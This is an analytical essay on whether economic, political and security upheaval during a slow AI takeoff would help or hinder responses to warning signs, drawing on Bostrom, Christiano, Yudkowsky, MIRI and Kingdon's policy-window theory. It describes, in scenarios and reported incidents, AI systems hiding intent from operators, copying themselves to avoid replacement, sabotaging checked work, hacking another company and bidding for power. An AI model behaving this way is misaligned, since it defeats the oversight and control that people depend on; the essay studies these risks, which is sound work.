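# Whether the upheaval of a slow AI takeoff would make warnings harder to act on

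## Slow takeoff, warnings and the time to respond

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 over how long it would take. Many who expect a gradual takeoff also think it would be safer, because small accidents would come before large ones and people would have time to learn from them. But AI that improves over years would also change jobs, politics and security, and the people who have to act on warnings would be living through those changes. The upheaval could make warnings harder to act on, easier to act on, or neither.

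In this debate, a warning is a non-catastrophic event, test result or discovery that shows a serious danger from AI. Upheaval is the economic, political and security disruption that AI causes before it can cause a catastrophe.

### How slow is slow?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). A takeoff starts when a machine matches the "human baseline", meaning a representative adult with the information sources and technology of a developed country in 2014. It ends when a machine reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and for each kind he wrote mostly about what people could still do while it was happening.

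Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries. Governments would have time to try one approach after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could apply existing systems to the new problem, but they would have no time to build new political institutions, surveillance regimes or network security protocols. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome would depend entirely on what people had prepared beforehand.

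Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. He modelled the speed of improvement as the design effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He expected the effort to climb steeply around human level, first because success would attract money and later because the machine would do much of the work. The argument was controversial from the start. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out the argument in ten steps and concludes against it. Most of its doubt concerns the step from high effort and low resistance to explosive growth.

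Four years later the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test. A takeoff is slow, according to Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the same pattern further down the scale, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The growth rates follow from the doubling times. If output doubles in T years, steady growth per year is 2^(1/T) − 1, which gives:

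| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The world economy has typically grown by roughly 3% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff means growth averaging about six times that rate for four years before the first year in which output doubles. Growth need not be steady, though. Annual rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% would also double output in four years, and the first year would look like an ordinary boom. Someone watching only the economic statistics might see two strange years rather than four.

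History mostly looks slow on this measure. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for cases where output doubled in n years before it had ever doubled in 4n years. It found one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the time agriculture began. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. The early figures are sparse, and two ancient cases are weak evidence for any forecast, but they suggest that a takeoff failing Christiano's test would be rare.

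Christiano's "slow" takeoff is close to Bostrom's "moderate" one, though their measures are not strictly comparable. Bostrom timed a machine's ability from human level upward, while Christiano timed the output of the whole economy, possibly from an earlier start. Christiano was thinking of a few years, and he warned that without preparation people could easily fail to respond well in that time. "Slow" is therefore less reassuring than it may sound, because the treaties and the trial and error that Bostrom listed belong to a takeoff lasting decades. He was much gloomier about one lasting a few years, in which he expected people to have to manage with existing institutions.

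As the term is now commonly used, and as it fits this debate, a slow takeoff is spread over years, and weaker AI changes the world before the most powerful AI exists. A fast takeoff is so short, or has so few early signs, that the world looks ordinary until shortly before it. The word "slow" has misled enough readers that some writers have tried to correct the misunderstanding. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, which discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares a gradual takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are gradual and continuous at every point but still too steep to ski. Davidson estimated in 2023 that takeoff would take about three years.

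### The continuity argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* illustrates why people find hope in a slow takeoff. The company used to picture human-level AI arriving in a single discontinuous moment, so all anyone could do was practise for it. It therefore treated its early language model GPT-2 with caution out of proportion to the model's power, at first declining to release it. It now sees a series of increasingly useful systems. In such a world, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing each system in turn also gives society time to adapt.

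OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing its products, which is a reason to look at the argument closely, though not a reason to think it false. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. AI improves gradually, with no sudden leap from weak to overwhelming.
2. Weaker systems fail first, and in ways similar to the failures of stronger ones.
3. People notice those failures and trace them to their real cause.
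4. Society can respond in the time that is left.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long expected a fast takeoff, disputes all of these premises. His objections appear in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), a transcript of his reply to Christiano and their conversation afterwards. On the first premise, he grants that every technology has precursors but denies that they must arrive early or do much. For example, an almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only an hour.

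His argument against the second premise is about incentives. Suppose one AI can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators and a later one can hide everything. The first AI has good reason not to act, since it would be caught, so the operators never see the small failure that was supposed to prepare them for the large one. He also thinks operators would misread the hints they did get, because a system that has half-learned to avoid whatever they would object to looks from outside like one that is behaving well.

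Those objections are serious, and a reader who accepts them need not worry about upheaval, because there would be few useful warnings for it to spoil. The dispute over upheaval is between people who grant, at least for the sake of argument, that gradual progress will produce visible failures, but who disagree about the fourth premise.

People tend to conflate two doubts about whether governments would act on warnings. One is that governments respond badly to danger even in normal times. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, Yudkowsky pointed out that the world was in some sense panicking about the virus, yet was not scrambling to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had mostly got their doses. He said politicians react in their own ways, which may not include anything that a person worried about AI would recommend. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If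 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dismisses as a fantasy the idea that a large enough shock would get the world working properly, and says the reaction might be minimal or might backfire disastrously.

The other doubt, which is specific to slow takeoff, is that the upheaval would make it harder for governments to act on warnings, even if they might respond tolerably well in ordinary times. The gradual progress that produces the warnings would also produce mass layoffs, new weapons and frightened rivals. If so, the first and fourth premises are in tension. The COVID example does little to settle the question, because it shows a weak response during a crisis but not how much of the weakness the crisis caused.

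OpenAI lists "societal disruption" as one of three broad kinds of failure, alongside human misuse and AI that acts against human intentions, and mentions rising social tension and inequality. It treats disruption as a harm to manage, but does not ask how disruption would affect society's ability to adapt. OpenAI also expects the world after human-level AI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* focuses on that combination. In forecasting, "continuous" progress follows the trend one would have drawn from past data, but that trend can be very steep, and being able to predict an insane situation is not much comfort.

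### Turbulence in the original argument

Bostrom had already raised this in 2014, in his discussion of moderate takeoff. He wrote that there could be geopolitical, social and economic turbulence as individuals and groups competed for position. The turbulence might get in the way of a well-composed response, or it "might enable solutions more radical than calmer circumstances would permit".

In his example, cheap digital minds gradually flood the labour market over several years. Laid-off workers protest in large numbers and press governments for higher unemployment benefits, a guaranteed living wage, or special taxes on employers who use the digital workers. He added that such relief would be fleeting unless its supporters could somehow build it into permanent structures of power. He also thought that rapid change might give small groups a chance to exert influence out of proportion to their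 size.

Bostrom's example of a protest march is suggestive, but the radical measures in it address the upheaval itself. Unemployment benefits do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping control. For the protests to make the takeoff safer, the political pressure created by layoffs would also have to lead to action on a danger that most of the marchers have not experienced. Bostrom did not explain how that would happen or say which of his two possibilities was more likely.

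Christiano also expected incredibly powerful AI to emerge "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening", with most people probably already alarmed. He thought AI that could produce something like 50% annual economic growth would come before AI that could produce 100%, most likely by years. He thought this mattered for strategy because other people were planning for a world that looked like 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive advantage.

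When Yudkowsky pressed him in 2021 on what he meant by "crazy", Christiano described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing that bid up the price of inputs, and speculative rises in the value of AI companies that paid for still more research. He estimated that spending on AI research was then around $10 billion a year and guessed it would reach something like trillions. Yudkowsky pictured people in the same period looking around nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right, with nobody able to say so in public.

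"Upheaval" covers very different disorders, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect on a government's ability to act. An investment boom on Christiano's scale would strain supply chains and make some people very rich, but it might leave parliaments and ministries working much as before. It could also give the companies concerned a great deal of money to resist regulation. Mass unemployment or a war scare would affect governments more directly.

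Looser versions of the continuity argument assume that institutions will have a few quiet years to absorb each lesson. Some readers of Christiano's post took "slow" to mean that the usual institutions would cope, although he had said nearly the opposite.

### Earlier than what?

Christiano also wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. This seems to favour warnings, since danger that is visible sooner leaves more time to prepare. Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner". He said that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than he does, counting from the present. The effects come earlier only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides also disagree about that date. On his version of the graph, the slow line begins to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and peaks later.

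In a hypothetical example, a fast takeoff reaches superintelligence in 2035 with almost no visible effects beforehand, while a slow takeoff begins to disrupt the economy in 2034 and reaches superintelligence in 2040. The slow takeoff produces six years of visible effects before superintelligence, but those effects begin only one year before the fast takeoff would have finished.

Yudkowsky conceded that the point might seem minor but said that such points add up. Both ways of counting matter for warnings. Whether a particular warning is useful depends on the time between it and the catastrophe, and by that measure slow takeoff does have the advantage Christiano claimed. The time available for preparation that needs no warning, such as basic safety research or training officials, depends on the calendar date of the catastrophe. In the example, the slow path gives five more years for that as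 well, but only because of the dates chosen. If both paths ended in 2035, they would allow the same time for preparation, but on the slow path the last part of that time would be in turmoil.

### Five marks of a slow takeoff

Measuring takeoff by output has another drawback, which is that output is some distance from what anyone is worried about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, came to think it a poor proxy, partly because the point of no return might come before growth picks up at all. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer do much to prevent the catastrophe. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, proposed to call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period leading up to that point has five features:

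- **Warning shots:** smaller failures, from which people can learn, happen before any catastrophic one.
- **Heterogeneity:** the AI systems that matter are diverse, and are not all adjusted copies of one model.
- **Risk awareness:** many more people are worried about AI, and much more worried.
- **Multipolarity:** progress is spread widely and not concentrated in a few projects.
- **Craziness:** the world is strange and changing fast, with many important things happening at once.

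He conceded that this definition is less precise than a growth rate, but preferred it because he thought a growth rate captures the wrong thing. He also remarked that listing the features separately leads people to ask whether some might arrive without the others.

That remark is more useful here than the definition. The continuity argument relies on warning shots and risk awareness. The worry about upheaval is mainly about craziness and partly about multipolarity, since a measure is harder to agree on when it needs the consent of ten competitors rather than two. If the five always occur together, warnings always come with disorder, and the only question is which effect is larger. The range of outcomes is wider if they can occur separately. A laboratory might discover a frightening flaw in a model while the economy is still ordinary, which is about the best case for a response. In the worst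 case, there are layoffs, propaganda and an arms race, but no failure that clearly shows the danger of losing control.

### Lead time and response time

Whether a government can act on a warning depends on lead time and response time. Lead time, L, is the time from the warning to the point of no return. Response time, R, is the time it takes to recognise the warning, agree on a measure and carry it out.

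There is a fair amount of agreement that R is uncomfortably long even without any upheaval. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will force a series of large decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time by default for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Trial and error is what the continuity argument recommends. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

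Amodei's 2026 essay also describes a warning that policymakers noticed but, in his view, responded to late. For years, he says, they saw AI as one more consumer app, and people who expected worse could not describe the dangers precisely enough to write good rules against them. Then his company's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that leading models posed real risks to cybersecurity. Many policymakers became more willing to act, but Amodei judged their first steps to be at least a year behind the technology. He is an interested party, with a legislative proposal of his own to promote.

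Upheaval enters as a multiplier. Let m be the factor by which it changes the response time, so that m is above 1 if upheaval slows the response and below 1 if it speeds it up. A warning is then usable if

L > m × R.

Some invented numbers illustrate the inequality. Suppose the lead time is 24 months and the response takes 18 months in calm conditions, which leaves six months to spare. The response comes too late once m exceeds 24/18, or about 1.33. If upheaval makes everything take half as long again (m = 1.5), the response takes 27 months and arrives three months late. If a crisis instead opens what political scientists call a policy window (a short period when measures that were politically impossible can pass) and so halves the response time (m = 0.5), the response takes nine months.

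How much upheaval matters depends on the ratio of lead time (L) to response time (R). If the lead time is ten years and the response time is still 18 months, upheaval could multiply the response time by six and the warning would still be usable. If the lead time is six months, even a calm government would respond too late, so upheaval can only help, though it would have to cut the response time by more than two thirds. Upheaval does harm when L is somewhat longer than R, and a takeoff lasting a few years could easily put many warnings in that range.

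The inequality leaves out the quality of the response. A government can act in time and still do something useless or harmful, and Bostrom wanted a response that was well composed as well as prompt. The inequality also treats m as one number, although upheaval may speed up some stages of a response and slow down others. Suppose the 18 months consist of 4 to recognise the danger, 10 to agree on a measure and 4 to carry it out. Upheaval might double the first stage because officials have many alarms to sort through, halve the second because voters are frightened, and double the third because agencies are overstretched. The total is then 21 months and m is about 1.17, which is still within the 24-month lead time. But if upheaval also set rival companies or countries racing and brought the point of no return four months closer, L would fall to 20 months and the response would come a month late.

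## The case that upheaval makes warnings harder to act on

Anthropic, a leading AI company, set out a version of this view in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gives two reasons to fear rapid AI progress. One is that nobody knows how to make very capable systems behave reliably well. The other is that progress would disrupt employment, the wider economy and the balance of power within and between countries. That disruption could be catastrophic in itself, and it could also make it harder to build AI carefully, "leading to further chaos and even more problems with AI".

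This describes a loop in which AI disrupts society, a disrupted society builds AI less carefully, and that AI disrupts society further. Anthropic says little about the middle step, except that companies or nations might start racing and deploy systems they cannot trust. It focuses on the people who build AI and hardly discusses governments. But in the same statement, Anthropic says that if safety turned out to be unachievable, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could concentrate on preventing dangerous AI. That plan depends on institutions that can still respond, and Anthropic's second worry is a reason to doubt that they could.

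Bostrom wrote in 2014 that turbulence might interfere with a well-composed response. Neither he nor Anthropic explained how, so the strength of the case depends on the explanations others have since offered.

### Too many emergencies

Suppose a government laboratory finds in March that a leading model tries to copy itself to outside computers when it expects its makers to replace it. A legislative committee might ordinarily hold hearings in May, but in a year of upheaval it is busy with a cyberattack on hospitals and a bill to extend unemployment benefits, so it delays the hearings until November. By then the company has released a new model and can truthfully say that the finding concerns a product it no longer sells, which means the laboratory has to start again.

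Emergencies caused by AI make warnings harder to act on than most other emergencies do, because they occupy the few officials who understand language models and are needed to act on those warnings. A wave of AI-assisted fraud takes up these officials' time in a way that a flood does not.

Delays of this kind can grow abruptly. Suppose decisions arrive at random, averaging λ a year, and officials handle them one at a time and can settle an average of μ a year. In the simplest model of a queue, a decision takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) years from arrival to settlement. If officials can settle 12 a year and 6 arrive, each takes two months on average. If 9 arrive, each takes four months, and if 11 arrive, each takes a year. Going from 9 to 11 adds 22% to the work but triples the delay. At 12 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

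Forethought gives a reason to expect the number of decisions to rise. Its paper imagines the discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

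If technological progress became ten times faster, people would not think or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules. Forethought compares this to a century of normal technological change among people who are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have to make decisions about new biological weapons, the legal rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space and AI systems that might seize power, and many of those decisions would be hard to reverse.

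Forethought claims only that such rapid progress would be hard to handle, not that it would be worse than the ordinary kind. Officials can take problems out of order, so if everyone recognises a warning as the most important problem they face, they will deal with it first. A crowded agenda does the most harm to warnings whose importance is unclear when they arrive, which probably include most early signs that people are losing control of an AI system.

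Crowding also depends on speed. If the same forty decisions are spread over ten years instead of two, they arrive at a fifth of the rate. Crowding is therefore a stronger objection to a two-year takeoff than to a ten-year one, and it gives no reason to prefer a two-week takeoff.

### Establishing what happened

Attribution here means the public or official judgement that AI caused a harm, and it can be hard even in quiet times. Suppose a country's card-payment network fails for two days. The cause might be a criminal gang using AI, a foreign military, an AI agent that went beyond its instructions, or an engineer who installed a bad update. If this is the only such failure that year, investigators can examine each possibility. If it is the fortieth, they will probably blame criminals, who caused most of the other thirty-nine. The one failure caused by an AI system acting on its own, which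 might have served as a warning about loss of control, is then recorded as ordinary crime.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University describes a similar problem with biological attacks. Doubt about the cause of an outbreak can weaken the authority to make decisions and make it harder to choose a proportionate response. Adversaries could also spread fake data to raise false alarms, which would waste time and damage trust between institutions. A society in upheaval would produce many false alarms even without an adversary.

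Even if people correctly blame AI for a disaster, they may draw the wrong lesson. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might use the attack to argue for building stronger AI. They might say that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that it was too stupid to notice the trick and that the remedy is a smarter model.

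*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automated limits and precautionary procedures can interrupt dangerous activity before anyone fully understands its cause. This helps in the first hours of an incident, but the limits must already be in place, and whoever decides when to switch the system back on will still want to know what went wrong.

Investigators also have to persuade other people. Suppose a company publishes logs that show one of its agents copying itself without permission. A rival calls this a marketing stunt, and someone circulates a forged version of the logs with a more sensational ending. Journalists expose the forgery, and many people conclude that the whole story was false. Belief in the incident then splits along party lines, and a bill that needs votes from both parties stalls.

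Forethought considers two ways AI could make this worse. Skilful persuasion that is easy to produce might lead people to believe more falsehoods, or people might become so suspicious of persuasion that they stop listening to good arguments as well. Either would make warnings less effective, because it would be easier to deny a real danger or harder to convince people with evidence of one.

The people who have written about this effect make fairly restrained claims about its size. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that society's collective ability to work out what is true would get worse, but not massively. Forethought thinks AI's effect on reasoning will probably be positive overall. It cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about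 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

An improvement on average might still do little to help in a dispute where a rich company or a government has a strong interest in confusion. Even without deception, people worry about different things. An illustrator worries about income, a parent about chatbots, and a general about drones. By contrast, Americans who heard about Sputnik in 1957 mostly had one rival in mind. Several AI warnings about different problems could leave the public anxious without agreeing on what it wants done.

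### Habituation and dependence

The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that around 2010, people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, but by August 2025 this had drawn little reaction. The incidents were of the least worrying kind, since the systems tried to escape in only a small fraction of trials, the situations were contrived, and the models may have been only playing a role. If a later system tries a little harder, it will not be news, and a more competent attempt after that will already seem familiar.

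This is habituation, in which people grow used to harms that increase in small steps, so that none of the steps prompts a response. It need not involve stupidity. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that advanced AI is dangerous or safe. They also assume that if it is dangerous, each new generation of models has a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster. After five generations without one, the probability that AI is dangerous should fall to

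0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.25.

Given their assumption, this person was right to halve their estimate of the danger. But if the danger appears only above some level of ability that no model has yet reached, five quiet generations are no evidence either way, and the estimate should have stayed at one half. Nothing in those generations would reveal that the assumption was wrong.

Upheaval would add frauds, blackouts and layoffs to a record that had been quiet. Society would have survived these troubles, so people might conclude that it can cope with whatever AI does next.

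As people get used to AI, they also come to depend on it. Suppose tests show that a model used in hospitals, banks and tax offices sometimes sabotages work it is supposed to check. Withdrawing it would delay surgeries and tax refunds. Two years earlier, staff could have gone back to doing the work by hand, but their employers have since laid them off. The regulator grants a six-month grace period, during which more offices adopt the model.

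*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists dependence on essential services among the things that make intervention difficult, along with fragmented responsibility and activity spread over many places, since stopping one component may leave the others running. Countries that gave up a dangerous technology in the past often had little to lose by it. Chemical weapons are not much use against a prepared army, and airships were already losing out to aeroplanes before the *Hindenburg* burned. A technology that does a large share of a country's office work would be much harder to give up.

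### Eight conditions for an effective warning

In August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which works on policy at the institute Yudkowsky founded, published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. The paper gives eight criteria for predicting whether an event will lead to effective action, but the team did not consider how general upheaval would affect each one. The last column of the table does this by applying crowding, confusion, habituation and dependence to the criteria.

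| Criterion | What it requires | Probable effect of upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Helps, since wider use of AI means more failures |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent a catastrophe | Harms, if delays or racing use up the lead time |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Little effect on a mass-casualty event, but harms a test result |
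| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to experience "a moment" | Harms, since the event merges with other troubles |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what observers thought plausible | Harms, since people already expect bad news |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Mixed: more suspects, but a public readier to blame AI |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed: more anger at AI, but more demand for AI as a defence |
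| Response availability | A sound policy is ready, with well-placed advocates | Little effect on existing plans, but their advocates may be busy |

Upheaval most clearly weakens timeliness, suddenness and unexpectedness. If a warning had to pass all eight tests, and had an independent 80% chance of passing each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If upheaval lowered the chance for these three to 60%, the overall chance would fall to 0.8⁵ × 0.6³, or about 7%.

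Such calculations deserve some suspicion, because a long enough list of requirements makes almost anything look improbable. The criteria are not independent, since a sudden disaster is usually visceral too. They are also not all necessary. The team concedes that society might wake up without a sudden event, although it thinks this would be much harder.

The attribution criterion is also easier to meet than it looks, because people only have to believe AI was responsible, whether or not it was. A frightened public that blames AI for everything would meet it, though the response would be somewhat worse. Upheaval probably does more to make attribution inaccurate than to prevent it.

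### A pandemic as a warning

The team's most detailed example is a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI. The team doubts that it would work as a warning, even though it would meet the most obvious criteria by being visceral, sudden and unexpected.

The first concern is that a severe pandemic would burden society with managing the harm while doing much less to slow the development of leading AI systems. A government that could have responded in time under normal conditions might still be building hospitals when the point of no return passed.

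This can be added to the comparison of lead time and response time. In the earlier example, a calm government had six months to spare. If a pandemic delays the government by *a* months and AI development by *b* months, the response still arrives in time as long as

*a* − *b* < 6.

A pandemic that delays the government by 12 months and AI by 4 makes the response two months late. If it delays AI by 8 months instead, the response arrives with two months to spare. The harm comes from the difference between the two delays, so an emergency that delayed both equally would cause no such harm. COVID-19 somewhat supports the team's assumption, since OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in mid-2020. A much deadlier disease might delay AI more, because chip factories and data centres need people to run them.

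The cause of a pandemic is also hard to trace. Researchers still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. To treat a pandemic as a warning about AI, they would have to establish both where the pathogen came from and whether AI had made a real difference to the person who built it. An engineered pathogen might carry no sign of AI's involvement.

The AI company's records might help, but the team sees several obstacles. The company may keep a conversation only if its safeguards flag it as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to flag it. The attacker could have spread the work across several accounts and models. The company might prefer to hide what it found. A competent attacker would avoid models that a company monitors and use one that runs on private computers.

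Finally, people might respond by wanting more AI. Companies have long advertised its benefits for medicine, and AI would very likely help to develop the vaccine. Governments might also pay for AI systems to screen orders of synthetic DNA. These could be good policies, but they would do little to restrain the development of more dangerous systems. COVID-19 is also a reason to doubt that governments would get even the medical part right. It caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little with cheap protections such as stockpiled equipment and wastewater monitoring.

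The team's most direct example of upheaval spoiling a warning is a cyberattack on power or water supplies. Such an attack would be easier to connect with AI, but the team expects that if a hostile state were responsible, the attack would probably come during a wider international crisis. People would direct their anger at that state and have little energy left for thinking about AI development.

The team concludes that quite possibly no warning will produce an appropriate response. MIRI wants governments to stop developers from building more capable general AI immediately, so it has a stake in persuading people not to wait for warnings. The team also left job losses for future work, although they may be the form of upheaval that affects most voters.

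### How much of this needs upheaval?

Much of the case would also hold in calm times, and only crowding depends almost entirely on upheaval. Habituation requires gradual progress, which a peaceful and prosperous society could also have, and dependence requires AI to be useful. Both might be stronger during a boom, when people don't want to interfere with what is making them richer, although layoffs do make dependence harder to reverse. Political division and doubtful evidence existed long before AI. AI would add to them, but even worried writers think the effect would be less than massive.

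Crowding also fits the inequality L > m × R most neatly, because it slows a response without ruling it out. With habituation, if nobody recognises the warning, there is no response to delay, and R is in effect infinite. Failed attribution can have the same result, since a government that never learns the cause cannot target it. Dependence can either delay a response or prevent one, depending on whether the regulator's grace period ever ends.

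The stronger the pessimists' evidence that society ignores warnings in ordinary times, the less difference upheaval can make. People shrugged off the early signs of AI lying and attempting to escape before AI had caused much upheaval. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former counterterrorism official makes a similar point about an older failure. In the official's experience, the signs of danger are often visible, but people fail to assemble them into a picture compelling enough to prompt action. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 called this a failure of imagination, and it occurred when the United States was not in any great turmoil.

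On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the best evidence that upheaval has a separate effect concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or infectious in order to study them. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts already feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. COVID-19 then drew the world's attention to pandemics, and many people thought a laboratory leak might have caused it. The website argues that a ban on the riskiest work would have sacrificed little, because few researchers do it and its benefits have been negligible. Yet in August 2025 such research continued largely unhindered worldwide, though the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The problem may even have become harder to solve, because it is now a partisan issue.

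If that is right, the pandemic made a ban harder to achieve by tying a technical safety question to a bitter political quarrel. Something similar could happen to AI safety if it became one side's cause in a fight over jobs. The example is not conclusive, because there was no ban before the pandemic either, and nobody knows whether one would have been adopted in a calmer decade.

The website's other historical example suggests the opposite. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them the chance. A shock can evidently lead a government to adopt a measure that has little to do with the shock's cause, if officials have it ready. Misjudging the cause of a shock would therefore not always prevent action against dangerous AI, but the action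 would depend on who was best prepared, and they might want something quite different.

Warnings about AI can at least get attention amid other emergencies, as the summer of 2026 showed. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, headlined its August newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet". On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported this in an issue that also covered the war in Iran. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to go truly mainstream and asked what anyone was supposed to do about it.

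Neither event fits the idea that upheaval simply keeps people from noticing warnings. But OpenAI was unusually well placed to respond, because it knew the agent was its own and could change its plans without a vote. A legislature would have had to establish the facts from outside and assemble a majority, in the same week that President Trump was saying the United States would claim the Strait of Hormuz.

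## The case that upheaval helps, or costs less than the extra time is worth

The other side makes two separate claims. The first is that upheaval speeds up the response, because frightened and injured people demand action and governments in trouble consider measures they would otherwise refuse. That would put m below 1 in the inequality L > m × R. The second is that a slow takeoff gives people so much more time than a fast one that they would be better off even if they responded more slowly and m were well above 1.

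### Harm that people can see

A minister who wants a costly rule against a danger nobody has seen has to defend it with an argument about the future, but after a failure can point to what happened. Amodei, who runs an AI company, wrote that much stronger action on AI might eventually be warranted, but that it would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules for it. If many officials think like this, visible failures would help persuade them to act.

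*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an everyday example of a warning that led to action. While living in Rome, the writer ate at the local pizzeria several times a week despite knowing it was unhealthy. After a routine blood test at work showed high triglycerides, the writer changed the habit almost at once, although they had learned nothing new about pizza. The comparison makes governments seem more able to act than they are, since one person can change their diet without anyone else's consent. The warning also came in calm conditions.

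In late 2026, disorder seems to have made warnings about AI more persuasive. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that a run of hacks and major technology outages had led people to take more seriously warnings that AI could endanger critical infrastructure. Some of the hacks were only suspected of involving AI, but this poor attribution still pushed opinion towards caution.

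Harm also gives people a reason to organise. The future victims of an AI that escapes control can't organise because they don't know who they are. A hospital group that has lost a month of records to an AI-assisted gang has lawyers, an estimate of its losses and probably access to a senator. Agreeing on a measure took 10 months of the 18-month response broken down earlier, and organised victims could shorten that stage. But they would ask for protection against hacking, because that is what hurt them.

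### Policy windows

The best-known account of how a shock turns into a law is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon. He wanted to know why some subjects suddenly got attention after years without it, and he drew on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport.

Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials notice problems through statistics, disasters and complaints. Civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists circulate proposals, revising and combining them over many years. Most are dropped, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to specialists in the field. Politics means elections, the public mood, changes in personnel and pressure from organised groups.

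A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join all three. This takes what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, advocates who put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for their opportunity. Windows usually close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, another story takes over the news, or a sympathetic minister leaves.

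This is why a proposal has to exist before the shock. Suppose public attention lasts six months after a disaster, drafting a workable bill takes five months, and passing it takes four. If the bill is ready on the day of the disaster, it passes in the fourth month. If drafting starts that day, the bill can't pass until the ninth month, which is three months too late. Drafting is also easier to hurry than what Kingdon called softening up, the slow process of getting specialists and legislators used to an unfamiliar idea.

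Kingdon's account also helps fill a gap in Bostrom's example, which is how protests over layoffs could lead to action on a different danger. Kingdon described how advocates of urban mass transit promoted much the same proposal first as a cure for traffic jams, then as a cure for pollution when the environmental movement was strong, and then as a way to save energy when oil was short.

Upheaval from AI could similarly lead to rules that also protect against other dangers. After a bank robbery by software, for example, a government might require companies to test their largest models for dangerous abilities and report the results. That rule would be just as useful against a model that tries to copy itself, whereas a grant to retrain workers wouldn't help. Upheaval therefore helps most with measures that address several problems at once.

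Some people in AI safety have recently begun to argue for preparing in this way. Earlier work often assumed that there would be no clear public failure before a catastrophe, so planning for such a failure seemed pointless. That assumption has become harder to defend. Companies replace their models often, and a model that expects to be retrained might make a clumsy bid for power while it still can. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one might overestimate its chances. If warnings are likely and people could respond to them well or badly, work on the response could matter a lot.

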